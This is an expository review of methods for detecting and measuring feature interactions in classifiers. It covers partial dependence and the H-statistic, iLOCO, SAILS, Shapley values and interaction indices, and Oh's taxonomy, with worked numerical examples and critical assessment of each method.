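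| Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Constant | Drug 1 term | Drug 2 term | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

Drug 1 has a term of its own even though it does nothing without drug 2, because half of the patients who take it also take drug 2. When attributes are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the score. Here each of the three terms has a variance of 1/16, so the interaction accounts for a third of the score's variance.

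### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

One can estimate these terms for any classifier by changing the data and averaging the classifier's scores. The partial dependence of the score on age, at age 70, is the average score after setting everyone's age to 70 and leaving the other columns as they are. Partial dependence on a pair of columns works the same way, with both set to chosen values.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use partial dependence to measure interactions. Let Fⱼ, Fₖ and Fⱼₖ be the partial dependence on attribute j, on attribute k and on both, each shifted to have a mean of zero. If the two attributes do not interact, Fⱼₖ equals Fⱼ + Fₖ. The H-statistic measures the gap between them over the rows i of the dataset:

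H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)².

The numerator is the variation due to the interaction, and the denominator is all the variation in the pair's joint effect. The following scores are for two independent attributes, each +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half.

| Score | Variation due to the interaction | Variation in the joint effect | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
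| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/3 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1 | 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 | 1/19 |
| 0.1·x₁x₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first score is the drug example on a different scale, since it is 3 when both attributes are +1 and −1 otherwise. The second contains the same interaction, but its H² is much lower because the attributes have larger individual effects. The third has the weakest interaction, but that interaction makes up the highest possible share of the pair's joint variation. H therefore measures this share rather than the size of the interaction.

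Friedman and Popescu point this out and suggest dividing by the variation of the whole score when an analyst is interested only in influential interactions. For the score 0.1·x₁x₂ + 5x₃, where x₃ is also ±1, this lowers the value for the first two attributes from 1 to 0.01/25.01, or 0.0004. An analyst could also report the numerator alone.

H also depends on how common the attribute values are. If a share p of patients takes each drug, H² for the drug score is (1 − p)/(1 + p). H² is therefore 0.33 when half the patients take each drug, 0.82 when 10% do and 0.05 when 90% do. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so comparing H between hospitals could mislead someone who wants to know whether the hospitals' classifiers treat the drugs differently.

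The calculation needs many predictions but no retraining. With 768 rows, as in the diabetes data, each partial dependence function requires 768 × 768 predictions. The eight attributes have eight single functions and 28 pair functions, which together require about 21 million predictions. Analysts can reduce this number by using a sample of the rows.

### Testing H against chance

A trained classifier almost never has an H of exactly zero, because it fits some noise. Friedman and Popescu estimate how large H would be without any real interaction. They fit an additive model to the data, use it to generate artificial outcomes for the original rows, train the full model on these and compute H again. The artificial outcomes contain no interactions, so any H above zero comes from noise or from correlations among the attributes.

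They tried this on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 attributes, of which only eight affected the outcome. Attributes 1, 2 and 3 had a joint three-way interaction, and attributes 4 and 5 interacted as a pair. The method found both interactions and no others among the ten attributes they examined. To distinguish the three-way interaction from three separate pairs, they used a version of H that subtracts all the pair effects. In data on house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, they found that the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio, but no three-way interactions involving the number of rooms.

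These comparisons used only ten artificial datasets each. With ten datasets, the p-value formula from Test 2 can't give a value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Friedman and Popescu instead compared H with the mean and standard deviation of the ten artificial values. This is enough to recognise strong interactions but leaves borderline ones uncertain.

### The choice of scale

Effects that add on the log-odds scale can interact on the probability scale, as with the two illness markers earlier. Suppose the log-odds of an adverse reaction are −3 for patients who take neither of two drugs, and each drug adds 2. If the four combinations are equally common, the same classifier has three different values of H², depending on which output one analyses.

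| Output | Neither drug | One drug | Both drugs | Interaction | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| label, with a threshold of 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The interaction in this table is the score with both drugs, minus the scores with each drug alone, plus the score with neither. For the probabilities, this is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24.

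The sign of the interaction also depends on the starting log-odds. If they start at −2 instead of −3, the probabilities are 0.119, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.881, and the interaction is zero. If they start at −1, the interaction is −0.24. Each drug adds 2 to the log-odds in every case, so a change in background risk alone can turn an apparent synergy into an apparent antagonism.

Both scales are valid. The log-odds scale shows whether the classifier treats the drugs as separate pieces of evidence. A hospital that wants to know how many people will be harmed should use probabilities. Adding the two separate increases in risk gives about 490 reactions per 1,000 patients who take both drugs, but the classifier predicts 731.

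The attributes' units can also matter. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) measures an interaction by the average absolute value of the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ, which is how quickly the effect of one attribute changes as the other increases. Measuring age in months instead of years would divide this average by 12 but leave H unchanged, so Najafi and colleagues first put all attributes on a common scale.

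Their measure requires a score with useful derivatives, which decision trees lack because their scores change in steps. Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at folds, such as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals the drug score when the attributes are 0 or 1. The mixed derivative of this function is zero everywhere except on the fold, where it is undefined. Najafi and colleagues round off the folds during the analysis, so they measure a slightly different function from the one the network computes. In a test on artificial loan data, when the network was large enough to learn the problem, the measure was high only for the two attributes built to interact.

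### Combinations that do not occur

Partial dependence treats attributes as if they could be changed separately. If age and number of pregnancies are correlated, setting everyone's age to 21 creates some 21-year-olds with ten pregnancies. The training data contain few or no such people to constrain the classifier's outputs for them, but H still includes these outputs in its averages.

Suppose the medical test entered in two columns is positive for 10% of patients. Three classifiers predict illness from it. The first uses only column 1, the second requires both columns to be positive, and the third requires at least one. The columns always agree in real rows, so the classifiers make the same prediction for every patient, and we could not distinguish them using any test data.

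| The classifier predicts illness if | H² |
|---|---|
| column 1 is positive | 0 |
| both columns are positive | 0.64 |
| at least one column is positive | 0.64 |

For the second classifier, the partial dependence on column 1 at "positive" is only 0.1, because column 2 is positive in 10% of the rows. Yet every real patient with a positive result in column 1 has a score of 1. H correctly describes the second classifier as a function of two inputs, but the interaction comes entirely from combinations of results that no patient can have.

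Correlation between attributes can also create an interaction during training. Friedman and Popescu note that a curved effect of one attribute may look like an interaction with a highly correlated attribute. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal too, and a learning algorithm may use either. For classifiers built from trees, they suggest a bonus for splitting repeatedly on the same attribute, set as high as possible without making predictions worse. The bonus discourages unnecessary interactions, but adding it requires control over training.

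### Ways to stay close to the data

One remedy is to change the condition that makes the ANOVA terms unique. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes Hooker's version, in which the averages that must be zero are weighted, for example by how common each combination of values is. Impossible combinations then have no influence. However, this requires estimating how common every combination is, and the dataset quickly has too few rows for that, as with the information measures. The terms for correlated attributes may also be correlated with each other, in which case their variances no longer add up to the total. When two columns are identical, even the weighted condition can't determine which of them an effect should be attributed to.

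Another remedy is to average over realistic rows only. This means combining age 21 with the other values of people who are about 21, not of everyone. Oh (2026) offers this option in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, drawing replacement values from similar training rows, but warns that it changes the question.

In the duplicated-test example, the first classifier predicts illness for every patient with a positive result in column 2, so column 2 appears to have a large effect even though the classifier ignores it. With these conditional averages in the formula for H, both columns appear to have the full effect, and the sum of their effects is twice the joint effect. H² is then 1 for all three classifiers, including the one that uses a single column, so the high value here reflects redundancy between the columns rather than interaction.

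Accumulated local effects are calculated by changing each row's value only slightly, so a 68-year-old is never scored as if they were 21. To measure the effect of age, one divides the ages into intervals such as 65 to 70. For each person in an interval, one calculates how much the score changes when their age goes from the lower end to the upper end and everything else stays the same. One then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest.

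For a pair of attributes, the method needs a grid of cells. With 20 intervals per attribute, the grid has 400 cells, so the 768 rows of the diabetes data would average about two per cell. Heiß and colleagues add that the resulting plots are hard to read and that analysts must already know which pairs to plot. The method is also of little use for the duplicated test, because a column with only two values allows no short moves.

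### Comparing the damage from removing attributes

Measures based on loss, a number that shows how wrong the predictions are, avoid impossible combinations by removing attributes and retraining. They compare the increase in loss from removing both attributes at once to the sum of the increases from removing each alone. The permuted random forest described earlier also compares errors, but it shuffles the two attributes instead of removing them and retraining.

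Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, extend a method called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", where a covariate is an attribute. Let Δⱼ be the increase in loss when a classifier is retrained without attribute j, and Δⱼₖ the increase without both j and k. Their measure is

iLOCOⱼₖ = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ.

In the bank's XOR table, a classifier with both attributes makes no errors, and one without either or both of them is wrong half the time. Removing either attribute alone, or both together, therefore raises the error rate by 0.5, and the sum of the separate increases minus the joint increase is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5. The result is positive because removing either attribute eliminates the whole interaction, so the separate increases count it twice and the joint increase counts it once.

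With squared error as the loss, iLOCO measures the absolute size of an interaction rather than its share of the total effect. For 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂, removing either attribute increases the loss by 9 + 1 = 10 and removing both increases it by 19, so iLOCO is 10 + 10 − 19 = 1. It is also 1 for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which has the same interaction, and 0.01 for 0.1·x₁x₂.

iLOCO is closely related to the interaction information in the earlier discussion of measures from data alone. Suppose the loss is the logarithmic loss in bits, there are only two attributes, A and B, and the classifier knows the true probabilities. Removing both then costs I(A,B;C), all the information they give about the class. Removing A costs I(A,B;C) − I(B;C), and removing B costs I(A,B;C) − I(A;C). Therefore

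iLOCO = I(A,B;C) − I(A;C) − I(B;C),

which is exactly the interaction information. It follows that iLOCO, too, is synergy minus redundancy and can be zero when the two cancel.

Little and colleagues treat negative iLOCO values as a useful by-product, because they identify attributes that are important but correlated. Suppose half the patients are ill and two columns contain the same test result, which is right 90% of the time. Removing one column doesn't change the error, but removing both raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. iLOCO is therefore −0.4, while LOCO alone would make both columns look useless. However, iLOCO is also −0.4 for two separate tests that are each right 90% of the time and have independent errors. When these tests disagree, the classifier can do no better than chance, so the second test doesn't reduce the error rate.

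Correlated attributes can give a positive value without any non-additivity, so Little and colleagues' interpretation of positive values as important interactions needs more care. Suppose the outcome is x₁ − x₂, where both attributes have a variance of 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Removing either attribute increases the squared error by 0.75, and removing both increases it by 1. The result is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = +0.5, even though the outcome is purely additive. The attributes are more useful together because each helps to cancel the part of the other that doesn't affect the outcome.

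### What iLOCO's intervals guarantee

Little and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for iLOCO. In the simpler version, they train four classifiers on half of the rows: one with all attributes, one without j, one without k and one without both. Each test row then gives one estimate of iLOCO, and the interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. If the rows are independent and extreme values are not too common, the share of 90% intervals that contain the true value approaches 90% as the number of test rows grows. The data's distribution doesn't need to have a particular shape. The true value here is the iLOCO for these four trained classifiers, and it can still be positive because of correlation.

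With 500 attributes, measuring every pair this way requires training 125,251 classifiers. Little and colleagues reduce the computation with minipatches, which are small random samples of both rows and attributes. They train thousands of models on different minipatches and average their predictions. To estimate the ensemble's performance without attributes j and k, they average only the models trained without either. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes this kind of inference as requiring almost no extra computation once the ensemble exists. However, the method works only on such ensembles, so an analyst can't use it on a classifier that somebody else has already trained.

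The guarantee for minipatches also requires the number of rows per minipatch to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rows in the dataset, a condition the experiments don't clearly meet. Little and colleagues used a fixed 20% or 50% of the rows in each minipatch. With 500 rows, 20% is 100 rows, while the square root is about 22. In their simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true value slightly more than 90% of the time, which is reassuring for those settings but doesn't guarantee the same coverage in others.

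They describe their procedure as the first for statistical inference about feature interactions, but Friedman and Popescu's 2008 comparison with artificial data was already a form of inference, as were the permutation tests in genetics. The claim to be first is more convincing if limited to confidence intervals for a measure that works with any learning algorithm.

### How well iLOCO finds interactions

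Little and colleagues published iLOCO in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In the 2025 version of the paper, they simulated datasets with 500 rows and ten independent attributes, and counted how often each method ranked the product of attributes 1 and 2 first among all 45 pairs. Both versions of iLOCO did this more often than the H-statistic, a Shapley interaction index and a method based on random forests. Each success rate was calculated from 20 repetitions, so small differences are not reliable.

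In another simulation, the outcome contained the three-way product x₁x₂x₃ and no pair interactions, so Little and colleagues expected no method to select the pair of attributes 1 and 2. The minipatch version almost never selected it, but the version with separate training and test rows did about a quarter of the time. Little and colleagues suggest that splitting the data made that version less stable.

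The definition of iLOCO suggests a different explanation. Removing attribute 1, attribute 2 or both destroys the three-way product. If the product has a variance of 1, iLOCO for the pair is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. In general, with squared error and independent attributes, iLOCO for a pair includes every term that contains both attributes, however many others it contains. The proof by Little and colleagues that iLOCO isolates the pair term leaves out these higher-order terms. By symmetry, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} should each come first about a third of the time, which is not far from what the split version did.

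The minipatch version probably avoided this because it could not learn the interaction. With ten attributes, a 20% minipatch contains two attributes, and an average of models that each use two attributes cannot contain a three-way product. Each pair also appears in only one of every 45 minipatches, so the ensemble represents its interaction weakly. The resulting values are enough to rank pairs, but they are a poor measure of how strong the interaction would be in a classifier trained on all ten attributes.

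Minipatch iLOCO ran much faster than the H-statistic. With 500 rows and 20 attributes, the H-statistic took 27 hours and minipatch iLOCO took 27 seconds. With 10,000 rows and 500 attributes, minipatch iLOCO took just over three minutes, while the H-statistic had not finished after six days. Some of the difference is because iLOCO ran on 11 processes and the H-statistic did not. The implementation of the H-statistic may also have been inefficient. Going from 250 rows and ten attributes to 500 rows and 20 attributes requires about 15 times as many predictions, but the running time rose by a factor of 340.

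Little and colleagues also analysed 1,728 cars described by 15 yes-or-no columns, with the car's acceptability as the class. They list "4 doors" with "5+ doors" among the most important interactions. No car can have both, so the two columns allow only three combinations. Any function of those three combinations can be written as a sum of one term per column, so the pair can't have a non-additive interaction on any real car. Its positive value must come from the dependence between the columns, from the way the ensemble was built or from chance. There are 105 pairs of columns, so about ten of the 90% intervals should miss their true values by chance.

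### The form of an interaction

A single number cannot show whether a second drug doubles the effect of the first, reverses it or matters only above a certain dose. Heiß and colleagues introduced SAILS in June 2026 to recover the form of each pairwise interaction. The method analyses one chosen attribute at a time and builds on accumulated local effects.

Take their example x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁x₂. The rate at which this score changes with x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with the same x₁, the first part is constant, so any remaining differences in the rate come from the interaction with x₂. SAILS uses this in four steps:

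1. Divide the range of the chosen attribute into intervals, and calculate how fast the score changes across the interval for each row in it.
2. Within each interval, fit these rates with a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the other attributes.
3. Test whether each curve is flat, and combine the results across intervals. An attribute whose curves are not flat interacts with the chosen one.
4. Compare the curves from different intervals to classify the interaction.

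If an attribute's curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the chosen attribute, as in x₁·exp(x₃). If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of two separate functions, as in x₁²x₄. If the shape changes, as in sin(πx₁x₆), SAILS draws one curve for each interval. The result can depend on which attribute the analyst chose. For example, x₁·exp(x₃) is linear in x₁ but not in x₃.

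Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on formulas with nine attributes, using 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions. With independent attributes and only pair interactions, it detected all five interacting attributes with very few false positives and classified their forms perfectly. It also worked well when some attributes were correlated, and it didn't flag an attribute that had a correlation of about 0.85 with x₁ but no effect on the score.

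Classification was more fragile than detection. With strong correlations, SAILS sometimes couldn't compare the curves, because different intervals of x₁ contained different ranges of the other attribute. After the researchers added three-way interactions, SAILS no longer recognised any products of separate functions, even for attributes that were not part of those interactions. Its errors were mostly failures to recognise simple forms, and it rarely reported one that wasn't there.

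These results are for the true formulas, whose interactions are known. Nobody knows exactly which interactions a trained model has learned. SAILS often reported that a support vector machine combined x₁ with every other attribute, including those that had no effect in the formula. This could be a false alarm or an accurate description of the model.

The researchers also applied SAILS to a model that predicts hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, from the weather and the time. The model explained 92% of the variation in the test data. They found that solar radiation interacted with all six other attributes, with approximate p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁵⁰. Even a weak interaction can produce p-values this small, because the calculation uses thousands of hours of data and a model's output, which has no measurement noise. Heiß and colleagues call the p-values a heuristic because the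 assumptions of the test do not hold.

None of the six interactions fitted a simple form closely enough to pass the threshold of 0.9, though wind speed came close at 0.889. The curves are more informative than the p-values. Predicted consumption was higher when strong sunlight coincided with high temperatures, possibly because of air conditioning, and when weak sunlight coincided with low temperatures, possibly because of heating and lighting. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the curves.

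SAILS currently handles only models that predict a number, and Heiß and colleagues leave classifiers to future work. Anyone who extends SAILS to classifiers will have to choose between log-odds and probabilities, and the form of an interaction may depend on that choice. Heiß and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that the fitted curves match the ANOVA pair terms. They base this on results for simpler models and support it with their simulations.

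## How does this differ from explaining a single prediction?

The groupings and interaction strengths described so far summarise a classifier's behaviour over many rows. A per-instance attribution instead divides one prediction among the attributes of one row. It could show a rejected loan applicant how much their income and debts each moved the score. The most widely used attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

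### The Shapley value

For a classifier, the players are the attributes. Let v(S) be the average score when the attributes in the set S keep their values from the row and stand-in values replace all the others. If S is empty, v(∅) is the classifier's average score, and if S contains every attribute, v(S) is the actual prediction. The Shapley value of attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

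where d is the number of attributes and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when attribute i becomes known after those in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i. With two attributes there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)].

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, list four properties that only the Shapley value combines:

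- The values add up to the difference between the prediction and v(∅).
- An attribute that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two attributes that always contribute equally get equal values.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

The formula needs v for every set of attributes. Eight attributes form 256 sets, and 36 form about 69 billion. SHAP, the software that made the method popular, therefore usually samples the sets, although it can compute exact values for classifiers built from decision trees.

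### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose a dataset has two attributes, x₁ and x₂, that are fair, independent bits. One classifier computes their XOR, and another computes the additive score 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Both output 1 for the row (1, 0).

| At the row (1, 0) | XOR | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v(2) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v(1,2) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each attribute | 0.25 | 0.25 |
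| v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) | 0.5 | 0 |

With XOR, learning the first attribute doesn't change the score, and learning the second changes it by 0.5. With the additive rule, each attribute changes the score by 0.25 in either order. Averaging over both orders gives each attribute a Shapley value of 0.25 for both classifiers, so nobody could tell from these values which classifier produced the prediction.

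The pair term in the last line of the table does distinguish XOR from the additive rule. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it equals the pair term of the functional ANOVA decomposition, evaluated at this row. They also give a second formula for the Shapley value, which adds an attribute's own term, half of every pair term that involves it, a third of every three-way term that involves it, and so on. This gives 0 + 0.5/2 = 0.25 for XOR and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for the additive rule.

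LIME, another popular method, explains a prediction with the coefficients of a linear rule instead of Shapley values. To get the rule, it makes many altered copies of the row, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits the rule to the classifier's scores for them.

Suppose LIME gives a copy of (1, 0) weight w if one bit differs and w² if both do. For XOR, the fitted rule credits each attribute with (1 − w)/(1 + w), which is 0.6 for w = 0.25 and 0.33 for w = 0.5. For the additive rule, the credit is always 0.5. LIME can therefore give the two classifiers different explanations, but its explanation of XOR depends on w, which is not a property of the classifier. At w = 1/3, the two explanations are identical again.

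### What replaces a missing attribute

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to replace missing values. An analyst can take the values from one fixed row, the baseline. They can also average over the values in all rows, as in the table above, or only in rows that match the row being explained on the known attributes.

The choice of baseline can make an interaction vanish. These are the results for XOR at the row (1, 0) with each possible baseline.

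| Baseline | φ₁ | φ₂ | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Many people would consider (0, 0) the natural baseline. Only the first attribute differs from it, so that attribute gets all the credit and there appears to be no interaction. The last line shows that averaging over the data is the same as averaging over baselines.

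With Shapley values, as with the H-statistic, the third kind of stand-in has the drawback of mixing the classifier's behaviour with correlations in the data. In the duplicated medical test example, suppose 10% of patients are positive and the classifier uses only column 1. For a patient with a positive result, averaging over all rows gives column 1 a Shapley value of 0.9 and column 2 a value of zero. Averaging only over matching rows gives each column a value of 0.45 and the pair a term of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9.

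Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same effect in simulated data with four attributes, one of which did not affect the outcome. When the attributes had correlations of 0.9 and the stand-ins came from matching rows, the irrelevant attribute appeared to have as large an effect on its own as the other three. That is defensible as a description of what each attribute reveals about the prediction, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the classifier uses.

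### Interactions when there are more than two attributes

In a larger dataset, the interaction between attributes i and j can depend on the set T of other attributes that are already known:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The pair term is the case where T is empty. A full explanation would have one term for every set of attributes, which is too many to read, so analysts usually stop at pairs. They then have to decide how to handle interactions among three or more attributes.

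The Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens (1999) averages Δᵢⱼ(T) over all sets T, much as the Shapley value averages the contributions of a single attribute. These averages don't add up to the prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values (2023) keep the averages for the largest sets in the explanation and adjust the values of the smaller sets so that the total equals the prediction. Oh notes that n-Shapley values recover the score's additive form if the score has no interactions among more than n attributes.

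The Shapley–Taylor index (2020) also preserves the total. If the explanation stops at pairs, the index gives each attribute exactly the effect it has on its own and divides the rest of the total among the pairs. Faith-Shap (2023) chooses the values whose sums come closest to v(S) across all sets S, while still matching the total exactly.

Suppose an alarm's score is 1 if four conditions all hold and 0 if a stand-in replaces any of them. The score then consists of a single four-way interaction.

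| Index, stopping at pairs | Each of the 4 attributes | Each of the 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values | −0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

All four indices give the pairs positive values, although no two conditions have any effect without the other two. The negative values are also easy to misread, since meeting a condition never lowers the alarm's score. They only offset pair values that would otherwise add up to more than 1. An analyst who reports such numbers should say which index they used and how large an interaction it can represent.

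The indices can still be informative. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The model's score was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. On its own, the word "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive pairwise interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

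### From single rows to a whole dataset

One could also measure interactions across a dataset by explaining every row and averaging the results, but positive and negative values can cancel. XOR's pair term is +0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average is zero, which would suggest that XOR has no interaction, but the average of the absolute values is 0.5.

When attributes are independent, every ANOVA term except the constant averages to zero, so the signed average would miss every interaction in every classifier, not just in XOR. Analysts need to average absolute values or squares instead.

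However, averaging the absolute values of single-attribute attributions doesn't distinguish XOR from the additive rule. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging each attribute's absolute Shapley values over the data and dropping the attributes with small averages. Under both rules, both attributes have an absolute value of 0.25 in every row, so the averages are identical. A plot of the individual values would show the difference. With the additive rule, φ₁ is +0.25 in every row with x₁ = 1, whereas with XOR it is +0.25 in half of these rows and −0.25 in the other half. This spread at a single value of x₁ is a sign that another attribute is involved.

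In Oh's tests on artificial functions with known interactions, the averaged absolute pair values always ranked the true pairs first for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, whichever local method he used. The H-statistic also ranked the true pairs first for random forests, but only 54% of its top-ranked pairs were correct for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. This is probably because H can be high for two attributes that hardly affect the predictions, so a little fitted noise can push such a pair up the ranking.

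### Describing how an attribute acts

In August 2026, Oh proposed a taxonomy that uses two effects to describe how each attribute acts in a particular prediction. The standalone effect, v(i) − v(∅), is the average change in the score when only that attribute takes its value from the row and the others take theirs from other rows. The in-context effect is the change when the attribute becomes known after all the others. The difference between the two is the interaction effect.

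With two attributes, the Shapley value is the average of the standalone and in-context effects. At (1, 0), the two effects are 0 and 0.5 for XOR, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the additive rule. Reporting both effects instead of their average therefore distinguishes the rules. Oh turns the comparison between the two effects into six labels.

| Label | How the attribute acts in this row |
|---|---|
| inactive | it has no relevant effect, alone or in context |
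| standalone | its effect is about the same alone and in context |
| amplified | the other attributes strengthen its effect |
| redundant | the others weaken its effect because they already produce much of it |
| gated | the others weaken its effect without replacing it |
| reversed | the others turn its effect in the opposite direction |

A reversed attribute can have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose two independent attributes are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score is x₁ + 2x₁x₂. At the row (1, −1), the standalone effect of x₁ is +1 and its in-context effect is −1, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Yet changing x₁ to −1 would raise the score from −1 to +1. A rejected applicant who saw only the Shapley values would conclude that this attribute did not affect the decision.

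Pair values also fail to distinguish some cases. Oh compares two rules that use conditions A and B. The first rule needs either condition, and in a row where both hold, A is redundant because B is enough. The second rule needs both, and in a row where only A holds, A is gated because it has no effect without B. The pair value is −0.25 in both cases. For someone who wants to change a decision, these are opposite situations, because meeting B makes A count only under the second rule.

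### How well the labels work

Oh trained classifiers on artificial functions and checked how often each method identified the right mechanism. His labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases, against 49% to 50% for a scheme based on an attribute's own value and its pair value. This comparison somewhat overstates the labels' advantage, because the simpler scheme scored zero on the redundant and gated cases, which together made up about half of the total. Guessing between those two labels in these cases would have raised its overall score to about 75%.

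The improvement also doesn't depend on Oh's way of estimating the effects. When he applied similar rules to n-Shapley values, adding the combined attribution of all other attributes, accuracy was 88% to 91%. He concludes that the taxonomy is the main contribution. His method was slightly less precise than the existing indices at finding which pairs interact.

On four real datasets, Oh compared attributes whose Shapley values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels. In two wines, for example, alcohol had Shapley values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted on its own in one and was amplified in the other. Since the most common label made up 47% of the cases, two cases drawn at random from the whole pool would have different labels at least 55% of the time. Nearly equal Shapley values are therefore weak evidence that two attributes act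 in the same way. These figures cover only the 812 of 3,360 cases in which the attribute was active and the label was stable.

In a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, Oh also found that the other attributes raised the effect of smoking by $7,198 on average for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30, and reduced it by $8,804 for smokers with a lower index. As with XOR, a signed average over all smokers would hide most of this interaction. The $7,198 figure comes from only seven people, though the pattern agrees with an interaction that analysts commonly include in models of these data.

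As a check, Oh compared the in-context effect of smoking with the change in the prediction when he switched a person's smoking status, and found a correlation of 0.96. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two measures were almost bound to agree. For a yes-or-no attribute, the in-context effect is the change from switching it, multiplied by the share of comparison rows with the other value.

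The labels depend on a threshold, the smallest effect the analyst considers relevant. At the default threshold, 95% of the labels on trained classifiers matched those on the true functions, but at a threshold ten times lower, only 60% to 70% did. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand a prediction, though that is the method's purpose.

### The case for explaining single predictions

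A person affected by a decision needs an explanation of their own case. If ASTRID puts income and debts in one group, an applicant learns that the classifier depends on the combination of the two, but not whether that combination counted for or against them.

Explanations of single rows can also reveal interactions that are too rare to affect an average. Suppose 3% of patients take each of two drugs, independently, so that only nine in 10,000 take both. A classifier gives a score of 1 to those who take both and 0 to everyone else. If Henelius and colleagues' procedure separated the two drugs, the classifier would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is too little to detect with a test set of ordinary size. The average absolute pair term is only 0.003, but the pair term for a patient who takes both drugs is 0.94.

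The H-statistic would also flag this pair, with an H² of 0.94, but Oh's tests suggest it may flag many unimportant pairs as well. To find the interaction by explaining single rows, somebody has to examine one of the nine patients. The classifier must also have learned the interaction from very few examples, and the explanation doesn't show whether it learned it correctly.

### The case for dataset-level measures

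A hospital can't tell what its classifier relies on in general from an explanation of one patient's prediction. It could explain the predictions for thousands of patients, but it would then have to average the explanations, which involves the same choices as any other dataset-level method.

Dataset-level measures can also be checked against the recorded classes. An ASTRID grouping implies that a classifier trained on suitably shuffled data will do as well on new rows as the original, and a test can show this to be false. Shapley values as described so far don't use the true classes, so they explain wrong predictions in the same way as right ones and don't separate real interactions from those the classifier learned from noise.

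Researchers test attributions against the classifier itself. Oh replaced the attributes that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. For the wine data, the average change in probability was 0.155 with SHAP, 0.148 with LIME, 0.146 with his own method and 0.097 with a random ranking. All three methods were much better than chance at finding attributes that affect the prediction, but this test doesn't measure whether those attributes are related to the quality of the wine.

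The two approaches can give very different impressions of how much classifiers depend on interactions. Over six datasets and six kinds of model, Oh estimates that interactions account for 42% to 79% of the explained effects, whereas Henelius and colleagues thought that classifiers often use few interactions. The results differ partly because Oh measures any change in the score, while ASTRID only detects changes that make predicted labels wrong. Oh's estimates are also likely to be too high because he lets positive and negative standalone effects from different comparison rows cancel before taking the absolute value, but doesn't let interaction effects cancel.

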